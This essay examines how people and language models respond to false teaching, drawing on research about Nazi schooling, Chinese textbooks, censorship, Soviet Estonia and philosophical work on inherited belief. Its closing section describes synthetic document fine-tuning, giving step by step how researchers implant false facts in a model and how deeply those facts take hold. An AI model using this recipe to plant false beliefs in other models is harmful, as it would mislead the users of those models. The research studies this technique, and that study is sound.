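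To find out whether this had lasting effects, Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used national surveys from 1996 and 2006. The surveys included seven questions about Jews, such as how people would feel about having a Jewish neighbour, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7. They analysed about 5,300 people in 264 towns, all with German parents and grandparents. They classed people as "committed anti-Semites" if they answered 6 or 7 to all three questions about whether Jews have too much influence in the world, are partly to blame for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims. About 4% of Germans met this definition.

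About 10% of people born in the 1930s were committed anti-Semites, roughly three times the share among those born after 1950 and more than twice the share among those born in the 1920s or the 1940s. After adjusting for education and other differences, Voigtländer and Voth estimated that people born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to be committed anti-Semites than everyone else, whose rate was 3.6%. The 1930s group also averaged 0.35 points higher across all seven questions, or about 0.3 standard deviations. Compared only with other people born before 1950, the differences were 3.9 percentage points and 0.20 points. That comparison seems fairer, since younger Germans grew up in a very different country.

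People born in the 1920s had spent longer in Nazi schools, and their average answers were more hostile than those of other generations. The women among them were more often committed anti-Semites, but the men were not, though their longer schooling might have been expected to make them at least as extreme. Voigtländer and Voth think that many of the most fanatical young men had volunteered for the Waffen-SS, where casualties were very high. They found fewer surviving men of that generation in places with more anti-Semitic activity before and during the war, which supports this explanation. Because the survey was taken fifty years later and could only reach survivors, these deaths probably made the effect look smaller.

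The youngest members of the 1930s generation raise a different problem, because a child born in 1939 was six when the war ended and had hardly been to school. Voigtländer and Voth reply that children can pick up ethnic prejudice before they start school, and cite a former Hitler Youth leader who remembered nationalist instruction at five. But the prejudice may also have come from parents, or from the bombing, hunger and flight that this generation experienced at a particular age, and comparing birth years can't separate these influences from the effect of the lessons.

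Respondents gave their opinions to an interviewer in a country where open anti-Semitism had become taboo. Some probably hid their views, which would make every generation look less prejudiced than it was, but the comparison between generations would be wrong only if some hid their views more than others. The questions also mixed belief with dislike. Respondents were not asked whether they still accepted the racial biology they had learned, and someone could have given up the biology and kept the hostility.

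### What parents and neighbours added

The Nazi curriculum was the same everywhere, but its effects varied by district. Between 1890 and 1912, several German parties campaigned mainly against Jews. In the third of districts where these parties had done best, nearly 8% of the people surveyed about a century later were committed anti-Semites, compared with just over 2% in the third where they had done worst.

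The gap between the Nazi generation and other generations was also wider in places with an anti-Semitic past. Voigtländer and Voth estimate that being born in the 1930s raised the chance of being a committed anti-Semite by about 4 percentage points in a town where nobody had voted for anti-Semitic parties, and by about 12 points where a fifth of voters had. They attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits existing beliefs. A pupil in such a town may also have heard the same claims from a teacher and a grandfather and treated the two as independent sources.

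The schooling seems to have had less effect on children in left-wing towns. In an earlier working paper, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, Voigtländer and Voth (2012) looked at places where the Communists and Social Democrats had been strong in the 1920s. They estimated that in a town without left-wing voters, people born between 1920 and 1939 would score 0.57 points higher than others on the seven-point scale. In the most left-wing towns, the difference was only about 0.12 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Children there were more likely to know adults who rejected what the school taught, though the survey did not ask what anyone's parents had said.

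The working paper's evidence about families is less convincing. A town's votes for the Nazis in the 1920s predicted hostility to Jews today only among respondents who said their family agreed about foreigners. But when the economists used votes from before 1914, the pattern for average attitudes was reversed. Only about a quarter of respondents reported disagreement, so these estimates are imprecise.

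Voigtländer and Voth also examined whether schools had done more than radio and film. Unlike schools, radios and cinemas were more common in some towns than in others. If they had been responsible, the Nazi generation should have stood out more in towns with more radio subscribers or cinema seats per person. It did not, and the number of Nazi party members made no difference either. The economists conclude that schools and youth organisations probably mattered most. This is an argument by elimination, because there were no towns without Nazi schooling for comparison. The number of radio subscribers is also a rough measure of what children heard. The study therefore gives better evidence against radio and film than for schools.

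### Did denazification change minds?

After the war, each of the occupying Allies removed Nazis from public life and tried to re-educate the population in its own way. The American programme was the most ambitious. It affected about a quarter of the people in the American zone, and the authorities made many Germans visit concentration camps or watch films about them. It often punished minor offenders quickly and left the most serious cases until last, when many of the accused escaped punishment. German support for denazification in the zone fell from 57% in 1946 to 17% in 1949. In Wolfratshausen, a rural district where 8,000 of the 40,000 inhabitants had been party members, the head of the district and an associate stamped every questionnaire "nothing prejudicial known".

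The British concentrated on powerful Nazis and dismissed fewer people. The Soviets removed high officials, especially judges, but encouraged ordinary Nazi Party members with no record of serious crimes to join the Communists.

About half a century later, committed anti-Semites made up 6.7% of respondents in the former American zone and 7.6% in the French zone, but 3.9% in the British zone and 3.0% in the Soviet zone. Average hostility was about 0.35 points lower in the British zone than in the American one, after adjusting for how each town had voted before 1933. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that whether Germans accepted or resented the process depended on how fair they thought it was.

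This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly, because it has no measure of how fair people in each town thought the process was. The zones also differed in other ways, since the American zone included most of Bavaria and the Soviet zone spent forty years under communism. To compare more similar places, Voigtländer and Voth looked only at towns within 100 km of the border between the British and American zones. The British side was 0.35 to 0.38 points less hostile when they adjusted for votes for the Nazis. When they adjusted for votes before 1914, which left fewer towns, the difference was 0.13 points and could have been due to chance.

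Denazification consisted largely of dismissals and punishments. Someone who lost a job over party membership learned that Nazi views were now dangerous to hold, but not necessarily that they were false.

### China's new politics textbooks

The German studies cannot separate the effect of lessons from the effect of everything else a generation lived through. A change of textbooks in China allows a better comparison. Between 2004 and 2010, the government introduced new politics textbooks for senior high schools, with the stated aim of giving students "a correct worldview". Provinces switched in different years, and only new entrants used the new books, so students who started a year apart in the same province could have studied from different textbooks.

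Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University in 2013. In essence, they calculated

effect of the book = (new-book students − old-book students where the book changed) − (younger − older students where it did not).

The second bracket removes differences between school years that would have appeared even without a new book. Comparing students within a province removes lasting differences between provinces, such as wealth. The table gives the main results.

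| Subject | What the government wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | More trust, and less belief that bribes are common and effective | Views moved as intended |
| Political system | A view of China as democratic, with caution about unrestricted democracy | Views moved as intended |
| Economy | Doubt about free markets | Views moved as intended |
| Identity | A stronger national identity shared by all ethnic groups | No clear change |
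| Environment | More concern for it | A slight move the other way, which could be chance |
| Political behaviour | Orderly participation, such as voting | No clear change |

Where views moved, they typically moved by 10 to 20% of a standard deviation. Cantoni and colleagues also estimated what share of the students who would otherwise have rejected a view came to hold it because of the book. The median share across all their questions was 8%, and the share was above 20% for more than a quarter of the questions. These effects are modest for a course that students had to learn for the university entrance examination. They are still notable, because the book evidently influenced students who could find other views online and knew that the Communist Party had political reasons for what it taught.

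The survey measured stated opinions, so students might have repeated what they had learned to write in examinations. The researchers therefore took most of their questions from existing social surveys, and the answers varied widely. For example, 65% of students rated their trust in local government 3 or less out of 5. The new book didn't raise trust in banks, charities or foreign investors, so it hadn't simply made students more agreeable.

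Only 18.6% of the university's undergraduates replied. This low response rate would distort the comparison if the new book had changed who answered, but the rates for the two groups differed by less than two percentage points. The researchers later gave a paper version to 446 students who had not completed the online survey, and 78% answered. The two surveys' results pointed the same way on 8 of 12 topics, but they differed clearly on political behaviour and on whether ordinary people judge leaders well. Peking University students are also unusual. They learn textbooks exceptionally well, which might make the effect larger than elsewhere, but they have a reputation for criticising the government, which might make it smaller.

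It is hard to tell how much of this teaching was false. The word "election" appeared twice in the old textbooks and 120 times in the new ones, and students who had read the new ones were more likely to know that China holds elections for village heads. They also rated China as more democratic, which does not follow from the existence of village elections. The effect resembles that of the selective wartime poster. The study does not show how long the effect lasts, since the oldest students had left school only four years earlier.

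### Giving students the uncensored internet

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested whether people living under censorship would correct false beliefs once they could read what they liked. They studied about 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave some of them, chosen at random, 18 months of free access to software that bypassed China's internet censorship.

Access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half of the students never used the software, and hardly any of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Neither price nor the risk of punishment had been the main obstacle, because similar software was cheap and the government had rarely punished people for using it.

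The researchers also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news. For two months, they sent a newsletter that listed news sites the government blocked and described how differently those sites reported sensitive events. For another two months, the newsletter included four quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*, and the researchers paid $2.50 for each correct answer. Students with both access and encouragement began to read foreign news and continued after the payments stopped. They also came to trust foreign news sites more. When the free access ended, about 23% of these new readers paid to keep it.

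Chen and Yang found that these students knew more about censored events, including ones the newsletters had never mentioned. They became more sceptical of the government, more pessimistic about the economy and more likely to plan to study abroad, but no more likely to plan to protest. In a ranking of all the students by knowledge and views combined, the typical student in this group moved from the 47th to the 55th percentile. Some of this knowledge spread to roommates, who were about 13 percentage points more likely to answer a question about a sensitive event correctly if the student who read foreign news knew about it.

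This study measures factual knowledge better than the others do because its quizzes had right answers. Students could also earn up to $3 for accurate economic forecasts, which gave them a reason to say what they expected. The measures of trust and future plans are stated opinions, and a change of opinion after reading foreign news isn't necessarily a correction. The students became more pessimistic about 2017 growth, but according to official figures China's economy grew slightly faster that year than in 2016.

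Students might also have been guessing what the researchers wanted to hear, so Chen and Yang sent the same newsletters to some students who had no access to the blocked sites. To check whether fear affected the answers, they asked half the students only how many statements in a list they agreed with, which hid their individual answers, and asked the other half directly. Distrust of the central government came out at about 70% in the first group and 69% in the second, so few students seem to have been hiding it. In the textbook survey, however, only 20% of students had rated their trust in the central government at 3 or less out of 5. The two surveys asked different students in different years, but the size of the gap suggests that the wording matters a great deal. Comparing groups that answered the same question is therefore safer than relying on either figure.

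In Nguyen's terms, most of these students seem to have been in an epistemic bubble rather than an echo chamber, since a few weeks of reading foreign news were enough to raise their trust in it. Yang concluded, in a summary by the American Economic Association, that "we need to tell people where to look."

### Knowing the official history without believing it

Soviet troops occupied Estonia in June 1940. An election with only one permitted list of candidates followed in July, and the Soviet Union annexed the country in August. For decades, Soviet schools taught Estonian children that the workers had risen against their government and that Estonia had joined the Soviet Union by choice.

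The Estonian psychologist Peeter Tulviste and the American psychologist James Wertsch interviewed six ethnic Estonians about these events. The interviewees had learned the official history at school as a fairly coherent story and knew the unofficial history only as a loose collection of anecdotes, but they believed the unofficial one. To describe such cases, Wertsch says that people have mastered a history if they can retell it, explain its logic and pass an examination in it, and have appropriated it if they also treat it as a true account of their own past. An examination tests only mastery, so every pupil could get top marks without believing the history they were taught.

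According to *History taught at school versus history discovered at home* (Tulviste, 1994), each child had to discover the rival account individually at home, with help from parents and other adults, family photograph albums, and books surviving from the 1920s and 1930s. These were independent evidence, since a photograph from 1935 does not depend on what a Soviet ministry later wrote. Families also had different albums and stories, so a child who compared notes with a friend could learn something if their accounts agreed.

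The Estonian case helps balance the evidence from Krestnikov's experiments with consistent false rules, where the models had no authors to tell apart. Estonian children knew which story came from the state and which from their grandmothers, and they seem to have preferred a disorganised account from a source they trusted to a well-organised one from a source they didn't.

However, six people are a very small sample. The researchers published their results in 1994, after Estonia had regained its independence, when few Estonians would have wanted to say that they had once believed the Soviet version. The interviews record what people said at that time about their beliefs, and cannot establish what they had believed as children. The sample also included no members of Estonia's large Russian-speaking population, many of whose families had arrived after 1940 and had no Estonian albums from the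 1930s.

An unofficial history can also become official and acquire gaps. For *Historical culture, conflicting memories and identities in post-Soviet Estonia* (2006), Wulf interviewed members of the country's intellectual elite about their lives. She argues that the new national history casts Estonians as victims and Russians as perpetrators, and leaves out memories that don't fit. A family's testimony about 1940 may be better evidence than the Soviet textbook, but it still covers only part of what happened.

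### When the teacher admits that the book was wrong

In Estonia, families contradicted what schools continued to teach, whereas Japanese schools themselves withdrew what they had taught in 1945. Japan surrendered in August, and in September the education ministry told schools to remove militaristic passages from their textbooks. Paper was too scarce to print new ones quickly, so teachers read out page and line numbers and pupils painted over the passages with brush and ink. Some books had little text left on a page. At the end of the year, the American-led occupation authorities also suspended all lessons in morals, Japanese history and geography.

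Many of the teachers who dictated the deletions had taught the same passages as sacred truths a few months earlier. In their memoirs, former pupils often describe this as the moment they stopped trusting teachers, and some say it taught them to question authority for life.

Their distrust was reasonable. Suppose a pupil is 90% sure that her teacher says what the evidence supports, which is odds of 9 to 1. The alternative is that he says whatever the ministry orders. She thinks that a teacher who followed the evidence would have reversed himself so suddenly with a probability of only 5%, and an obedient one with a probability of 95%:

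new odds = 9 × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.47

Her confidence in him falls to about 32%, which shows that even a true correction can damage the credibility of the person who makes it. She now has good reason to doubt the old lesson but less reason to believe the new one, because an obedient teacher would have taught that too.

The student need not distrust everything her teacher says. A teacher who follows orders is still reliable on subjects where the ministry has no reason to lie, such as long division. To work out which lessons to keep, she would need to know why he taught the false ones. He may have believed them, or he may have been afraid. Explaining his reasons would give her some evidence about his other lessons, which she wouldn't get if he only read out line numbers.

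Another weakness of the ink was that it marked a passage as unacceptable without providing a true account to replace it, much like the bare denial that paint had caused the warehouse fire. It didn't even show that the passage was false, so a pupil could have concluded that it was true but that the Americans disliked it.

Memoirs are weak evidence of how common these reactions were. Memoirists are more likely than other people to be writers and scholars, and learning to doubt authority makes a good start to such a person's life story. Pupils who painted over the lines and thought no more about it left few records. The memoirs also describe attitudes to teachers, and contain little about whether the pupils had believed the deleted passages or how long they went on believing them.

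### Which conditions went with correction?

Access to the truth mattered less than one might expect. The Beijing students could read almost any newspaper in the world but mostly didn't, while Estonian children had a few old books and albums and learned from them a different history than the one taught in school. Adults had told the Estonian children there was something to find. In Beijing, a newsletter and small payments got the students to look, and once they had seen what foreign newspapers offered, many no longer needed the payments.

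Hearing the rival account from someone they already trusted also seems to have helped learners. Parents and neighbours had that trust in Estonia, and probably in left-wing German towns. The American occupiers in Germany did not, and their methods may have reduced what trust they had. In both places where local people seem to have protected children, the children could also hear the rival account while the school was still teaching the false one. It may be easier to keep a child from accepting a falsehood than to correct it in an adult, but none of these studies compared the two.

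The German and Estonian evidence also cannot distinguish people who believed the lesson and later rejected it from people who never believed it. A 70-year-old in a left-wing town who has no hostility to Jews might have either history. To tell them apart, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they encountered the rival account. Of these studies, only the Beijing experiment did this, and it dealt mainly with recent news and opinions of the government rather than school history.

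## What should people conclude when they learn that a belief came from their schooling?

In 1961 the Canadian philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study, mainly because Europe seemed more exciting than Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to ask whether each claim was analytic or synthetic. An analytic truth, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", is true because of what its words mean, while the truth of a synthetic one, such as "Some bachelors live in Montreal", also depends on the world. In his second year he read an article in which Harvard's W. V. Quine rejected this distinction. Cohen worked through the arguments, read several replies and decided that Quine was wrong.

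Most philosophers of G. A. Cohen's generation who had studied at Harvard agreed with Quine in rejecting the analytic/synthetic distinction, while most of those from Oxford did not. Cohen, who had studied at Oxford and accepted the distinction, admitted that he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a lecture in the Gifford Archives, he calls this "disturbing", because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think that the distinction is sound.

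Cohen was an adult who had read both sides, and nobody had tried to deceive him. A pupil who discovers that a ministry dictated her history book has more reason to doubt what she was taught. But both must decide how much a belief's origin should count against it.

### Cohen's argument

Cohen turned his worry into an argument with three premises. Slightly simplified, and with p and q standing for rival claims, they are:

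1. It is not rational to believe p rather than q if you know that you have no good reason to.
2. You have no good reason to believe p rather than q if you cannot justifiably think that your grounds for p are better than other people's grounds for q.
3. Many people who keep the beliefs of their upbringing can easily see that their grounds are no better than their rivals', and that upbringing explains why they believe p and not q.

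It follows that these people's beliefs are irrational.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Cohen defends it by saying that your grounds have to make p more likely than not, which they can't do if someone else's grounds make q just as likely. To defend the third premise, he imagines twin sisters separated at birth, one now a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. When they meet, neither hears an argument she didn't already know, but each realises that she would almost certainly hold her sister's faith if she had been raised in her sister's home.

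The argument does not apply to people who grew up believing that the Earth is round. In another home they might have learned that it is flat, but they can point to overwhelming evidence that it isn't. The sisters have no comparable evidence. Oxford probably taught a deeper case for the distinction than outsiders hear, but that does not help Cohen, because Harvard will have taught an equally deep case against it.

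Cohen was not sure his argument was sound. He called it a paradox because the premises look right, yet few people think all such beliefs are irrational. He kept believing in the distinction and in the egalitarian politics of his communist childhood.

### Is there a mistake in the argument?

Boot, in an essay also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, argues that the third premise is false. People who have thought hard about an inherited belief usually consider their grounds better than their rivals', as Cohen did after reading Quine. Some also change their minds, as David Hume did when he gave up the Presbyterian faith he grew up in. Upbringing therefore can't fully explain what people believe after reflection.

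Boot also distinguishes what first caused a belief from what sustains it now. A chemist may first have believed in atoms because a teacher said so, but believe in them now because of her own experiments. Finally, he argues that a belief can be rational without being conclusively better supported than its rivals. Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein disagreed about the nature of physical reality and neither could prove the other wrong, but it would be strange to call either irrational.

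The example of Bohr and Einstein shows that grounds can be better without settling the matter. Boot's claim that people escape Cohen's charge simply by denying that they lack good reasons is less convincing, because the most thoroughly indoctrinated pupil would deny it most firmly. The chemist is in a good position because her experiments would have come out the same whatever her teacher had said. Cohen's verdict on Quine might have been different under other teachers, since he reached it after a year of learning at Oxford how to judge such arguments. Boot partly accepts this. He thinks it is still irrational to hold an inherited belief without any doubt, because upbringing also influences how people reflect.

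### Luck, disagreement and tolerance

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that learning where a belief came from should cause little worry. If you have good reasons for the belief, they are still good, and you can count yourself lucky that your upbringing led you to the right view.

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, answers with cases where this reaction would be absurd. Suppose you learn that somebody hypnotised you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine (it is actually Augusta). On Dworkin's view, you could reply that Portland is the capital, so you were lucky that the hypnotist chose the right city. This reply relies on the belief that the hypnosis has put in doubt. Vavova notes that Dworkin was willing to accept such consequences.

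Dworkin is right that the history of a belief doesn't refute the arguments for it. Someone who can reconsider those arguments clearly may find that they are sound. But hypnosis, or a long enough schooling, may also have affected the person's ability to judge them.

Roger White, another philosopher, agreed that Cohen had reason to worry, but thought the only reason was disagreement. Many able people reject the distinction, and the Oxford and Harvard story draws attention to them. To test this, White imagined a version in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any it had would side with Quine. White granted that Cohen should still worry, but thought this was because those students would have disagreed with him.

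Counting possible disagreement makes disagreement cover too much, because somebody could always have disagreed. Vavova also points out that people might discover that a dictator had brainwashed them all, which would give them a reason to doubt their beliefs even though nobody disagrees. False schooling can produce the same situation on a smaller scale. If every adult in a country learned the same account of a war, their agreement results from the teaching and is not evidence that the account is true.

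*Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield, 2014) offers a more comforting answer. It defends permissivism, the view that the same evidence can sometimes make more than one belief rational. Palaeontologists who have read the same papers disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it seems unlikely that everyone on one side is irrational. They may weigh the evidence by different standards, and more than one set of standards may be reasonable.

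To see what this implies about upbringing, Schoenfield considers a student who solves a logic problem and then learns that the teacher may have put a reason-distorting drug in the coffee. The student could worry that the answer is irrational or that it is false. These worries usually go together, but permissivism separates them. Schoenfield imagines a perfectly rational man, alone in a cave, who reasons his way to the belief that God exists. He knows that his evidence also permitted the opposite conclusion. If he sets his own reasoning aside, he has no grounds to expect that he reached the true answer rather than the other rational one. If he had to give up his belief on these grounds, so would anyone whose evidence permits two answers, even if nothing had influenced them. Permissivists must therefore reject that requirement and worry only about whether a belief is rational.

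On this view, a woman from a religious community can keep her faith after learning that she would have been an atheist if she had grown up in a different community. Her community gave her reasonable standards along with the belief, and the other community would have done the same. Cohen's belief is harder to defend, because he already had standards when he arrived in Oxford, and his teachers may have persuaded him of something that conflicts with those standards.

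Oddly, this makes beliefs from early childhood less suspect than beliefs from graduate school. Early beliefs tend to fit everything else a person thinks, but so does a coherent falsehood taught from the age of six. Schoenfield limits her defence to questions on which the evidence permits opposite answers, and says that people who rely on it must accept that the opposite belief is as rational as their own. The defence may work for some questions about God, but not for the question of which army crossed the border first if the archives settle it. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, also argues that appealing to different standards fails to show why a choice between two rational beliefs isn't arbitrary.

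### When the origin of a belief is evidence of a mistake

Vavova proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. She uses "mistaken" to include being irrational, unreliable or overconfident, as well as being wrong. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. Every belief has some causes unrelated to its truth, so discovering one is a reason to revise the belief only if it makes a mistake probable, not merely possible.

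Her main example is an imaginary experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients, and leave convinced that the therapy works. The researchers then write to say that half of the participants saw a video with hidden cues, that everyone who saw it found the data compelling, and that they can't tell you which group you were in.

It is possible to work out how much this should matter. Suppose you started at 50%. Without the cues, you would have found the data convincing with a probability of 90% if the therapy works and 10% if it doesn't. Before the letter, being convinced therefore justified 90% confidence. After it, you have to allow for a 50% chance that you would have been convinced either way:

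chance of being convinced if the therapy works = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95

chance of being convinced if it doesn't = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

new confidence = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.55) ≈ 63%

If the researchers had shown the cues to only 30% of participants, your estimate would be about 72%. If they had shown them to everybody, it would be back at 50%, because your conviction would not be evidence for or against pet therapy. You could still ask someone who hadn't seen the video to read the data.

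Hypnosis is like the version in which everyone saw the cues. The hypnotist who made you feel that Portland is the capital of Maine could just as easily have chosen Bangor, so your feeling is not evidence, and you should be as unsure as you would have been without it. Pupils are in the same position if their school would have convinced them of its account of the war whether or not it was true.

An outdated textbook calls for a milder response. The pupil who learned in 1960 that humans have 48 chromosomes might notice years later that her book was printed in 1950. Even without knowing the right number, she now has reason to think that some of the book is out of date, so she should become less sure that the number is 48. She has much less reason to doubt the chapter on the four chambers of the heart, which biologists had understood for centuries.

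Most of what people learn in an ordinary upbringing needs no revision. Children learn from their parents that fire burns and that Paris is in France. They might have believed something else if their parents had said it, but nothing suggests that parents usually get these things wrong.

Religion and politics are harder, because careful parents in different homes teach opposite things. Here Vavova largely agrees with Cohen. Leaving the distinction itself aside, he thought Oxford and Harvard equally good at training philosophers. If there is a fact of the matter, one group of students must be wrong, and he had no independent reason to think that it was the other one. He could have kept his confidence if he had known, for example, that Quine was enormously charismatic and Oxford's A. J. Ayer a bore, since Harvard's students would then have been more likely to follow their teacher blindly. (She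 doesn't suggest that this was so.)

Many discoveries about where a belief came from fall between hypnosis and learning that fire burns. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls some of these "gray cases" and argues that they can matter even when they don't defeat the belief. For example, suppose a woman whose father is a police officer is convinced by a study favourable to the police. She doesn't have to reject the study because of her father, but she has a good reason to reread it or look for a second one.

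### What if every check came from the same school?

Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose beliefs form an upside-down pyramid, with the analytic/synthetic distinction at the bottom and everything else resting on it. To judge the distinction independently, he would have to set aside all his beliefs, leaving him nothing to judge it with. Her principle doesn't require him to revise any of them, because he has no independent reason to think he is mistaken.

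A stricter principle would tell people to lower their confidence unless they had independent reason to think themselves reliable. White objected that this leads to general scepticism, since nobody can check all their beliefs without using some of them, and concluded that people must sometimes rely on their own reasoning to endorse it. Vavova thinks this concedes too much. People can't dismiss evidence of an ordinary mistake by appealing to the disputed belief, but without such evidence they don't have to prove that no mistake has occurred.

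This avoids scepticism, but it has a strange result for victims of false teaching. If a ministry lies about one war, its pupils still have plenty of other knowledge that might count against the lie. If it controls every lesson, newspaper and museum, they may never have an independent reason to doubt what they were taught. Under this principle, the people with the worst education would therefore have the least to revise. Any rule for responding to evidence probably has this limit, because it can't help people who don't have any evidence.

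Few learners are so badly off. A belief can come from the same school as the disputed one without depending on it. Vavova suggests that Cohen might have learned in an Oxford psychology class about the influence of charismatic teachers. That knowledge would come from Oxford, but it wouldn't depend on whether the analytic/synthetic distinction is sound. Similarly, a pupil can use the arithmetic she learned at school to add up the casualty figures in her history book.

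Lessons about whom to trust cause more difficulty. Suppose a pupil is judging what her school taught about who started a war, and she has heard only from the teacher whose honesty is in question that foreign historians take money to lie. She can't use that claim as evidence that he is honest, though she might think she can because it isn't about who started the war. Vavova acknowledges that philosophers need to say more about what counts as independent. One sensible addition would be to set aside anything that the suspected teacher had a motive to invent and that nobody else confirms. In an echo chamber, where members have learned to distrust all outsiders, this would include most of what the pupil believes about whom to trust.

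### Demolishing the house or repairing the ship

In his *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes recalls that he had accepted many falsehoods as a child and that everything he had since built on them was doubtful. He resolved to demolish all his opinions and rebuild from foundations he could not doubt. He had a good reason to do this all at once, because an error learned early can spread to many later beliefs, and someone who checks those beliefs one at a time may be relying on others that contain the same error.

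Descartes had less success rebuilding his beliefs. He was soon certain that he existed, but to justify believing in the physical world again, he needed to prove that God exists and is not a deceiver. One of his proofs assumed that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect, an idea familiar from the scholastic philosophy of his schooldays, so even he seems to have kept some of what he was taught. Most philosophers today would also say that nobody can know much without relying on what other people say.

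The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath thought such a demolition was impossible. He compared people revising their beliefs to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea, without a dry dock. The sailors can replace any plank, but they have to stand on the others while they do it. Similarly, people can correct any belief without having to correct all of them at once.

Revising one belief at a time while relying on the rest works well for an isolated error. A former pupil can replace 48 chromosomes with 46 and keep the rest of her biology. The method offers less hope to someone taught a coherent false history, because she will judge each new belief by how well it fits neighbouring beliefs that are also false. Nguyen argues for this reason that people cannot escape an echo chamber by reconsidering one belief at a time. Correction also requires information from outside, which members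 of an echo chamber have learned to reject.

### Starting again with equal trust

Nguyen describes a teenager whose parents, relatives and teachers all belong to an echo chamber. She is curious, looks up new sources and checks whether they are reliable. But she has to judge them by what she already believes, so she rejects the good ones. Nguyen thinks she may be entirely blameless, since children have little choice but to trust their parents.

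Her trouble comes from the order in which she heard things. If she had met the outside world first, the echo chamber's claims would have looked strange to her. But the order in which a person receives evidence shouldn't matter. Nguyen therefore proposes a "social epistemic reboot", in which she temporarily suspends her inherited beliefs, above all those about whom to trust, and listens to every source again with the same initial trust. Unlike Descartes, she may rely on her senses and on other people's word, and she doesn't need certainty. Sources can lose her trust later if they prove unreliable. The reboot would also undo the effect of any warnings she had accepted in advance about what outsiders would say.

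Trusting everyone equally has its own dangers. A newcomer who does so can easily mistake five copies of one report for five independent reports. Some people are also right to distrust most of those around them, and the reboot would leave them worse off. It makes sense only for someone with a reason to suspect that her upbringing misled her. As Nguyen admits, members of an echo chamber are unlikely to have such a reason, because they already have an explanation for whatever outsiders tell them.

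Nguyen's example of someone who escaped is Derek Black, the child of a neo-Nazi. The movement groomed Black as a future leader, and Black became a star of white nationalist talk radio as a teenager. At college, almost everyone shunned Black. Then Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish student, began inviting Black to his Shabbat dinners. Stevenson was consistently kind and gradually won Black's trust. Black eventually left the movement and publicly opposed it. According to Nguyen, this took years of rebuilding, in which Black explored Arabic literature, rap, the mainstream news and much else with a general attitude of trust.

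The dinners may have worked partly because they gave Black independent evidence. White nationalists had told Black what Jews were like, and at Stevenson's table Black could check those claims firsthand, without relying on any newspaper.

It is less clear that Black's change was a reboot. The journalist Eli Saslow, whose reporting Nguyen relies on, also describes long arguments about studies and statistics with another student, Allison Gornik. That part sounds more like the gradual rebuilding Neurath described, with friends supplying the evidence. We also can't tell from one case how often friendship has this effect, or whether the earlier shunning helped or hindered the change.

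If trust has to come first, leaving an echo chamber depends on people outside it as much as on the person inside. Someone must be patient and generous, perhaps for years, towards a person who may never change. The people best placed to disprove an echo chamber's claims are often those it attacks, and Stevenson would have done nothing wrong by staying away. Nguyen leaves open how outsiders could reliably build such trust. They would also have to deserve it, because a recruiter for another extremist group can be just as welcoming.

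## Can a language model find out that a fact it was trained on is false?

Studies of false schooling have to estimate what people would have believed if they had gone to a different school. With a language model, researchers can choose the falsehood themselves, keep a copy of the model that wasn't taught it, and question both copies as often as they like. Such experiments suggest that a model rarely finds the error by reasoning more, even after being told there is one. It does better if the falsehood contradicts much of what it has already learned, or if it reads a detailed account of the truth.

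### How researchers implant a false fact

Rowan Wang and colleagues published an early version of synthetic document fine-tuning in April 2025, and Slocum and colleagues built on it. To implant the claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, they went through these steps:

1. They started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which 450°F is the standard temperature, with reasons and consequences.
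2. A language model listed types of document that might mention this, such as textbooks and news articles. It then thought of specific documents of each type and wrote them.
3. The same process included a round of criticism and revision, which made the documents state the claim more clearly and agree better with the description.
4. The researchers put a short tag at the start of each document and mixed 40,000 of the documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
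5. They trained the model to predict the next word of this mixture, much as in pretraining, but did not train it to predict the tag.

A model trained without the tag and the web pages tends to bring up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations. Including them in training lets the model learn to expect cakes after the tag but not everywhere else. Writing the documents cost about $80 per fact.

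Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible claims needed more. The documents had to agree with the description and support the claim directly, but they did not have to look realistic. Replacing the invented experts and institutions with famous ones, or removing them, made no difference. This is consistent with the experiment in which a model learned to favour definitions with a reliable tag, because that tag had a record of being right and these experts did not.

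A model trained on 40,000 rewordings of the description answered direct questions about as well as one trained on varied documents, but it was much less likely to use the claim in distantly related tasks.

The method also works for material that isn't false. Anthropic uses it to train its chatbot, Claude, to behave as intended, with documents that fit the company's written principles.

### Which falsehoods go deep?

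Slocum and colleagues measure belief depth by checking whether a model uses an implanted fact in related tasks, whether it keeps to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the fact resembles its activity for true ones. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, and sorted the facts by plausibility.

| Class | Example | What the model had already learned |
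|---|---|---|
| Event after its training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Event before its training data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
| Subtle error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Background knowledge that contradicts it on inspection |
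| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that contradicts it |

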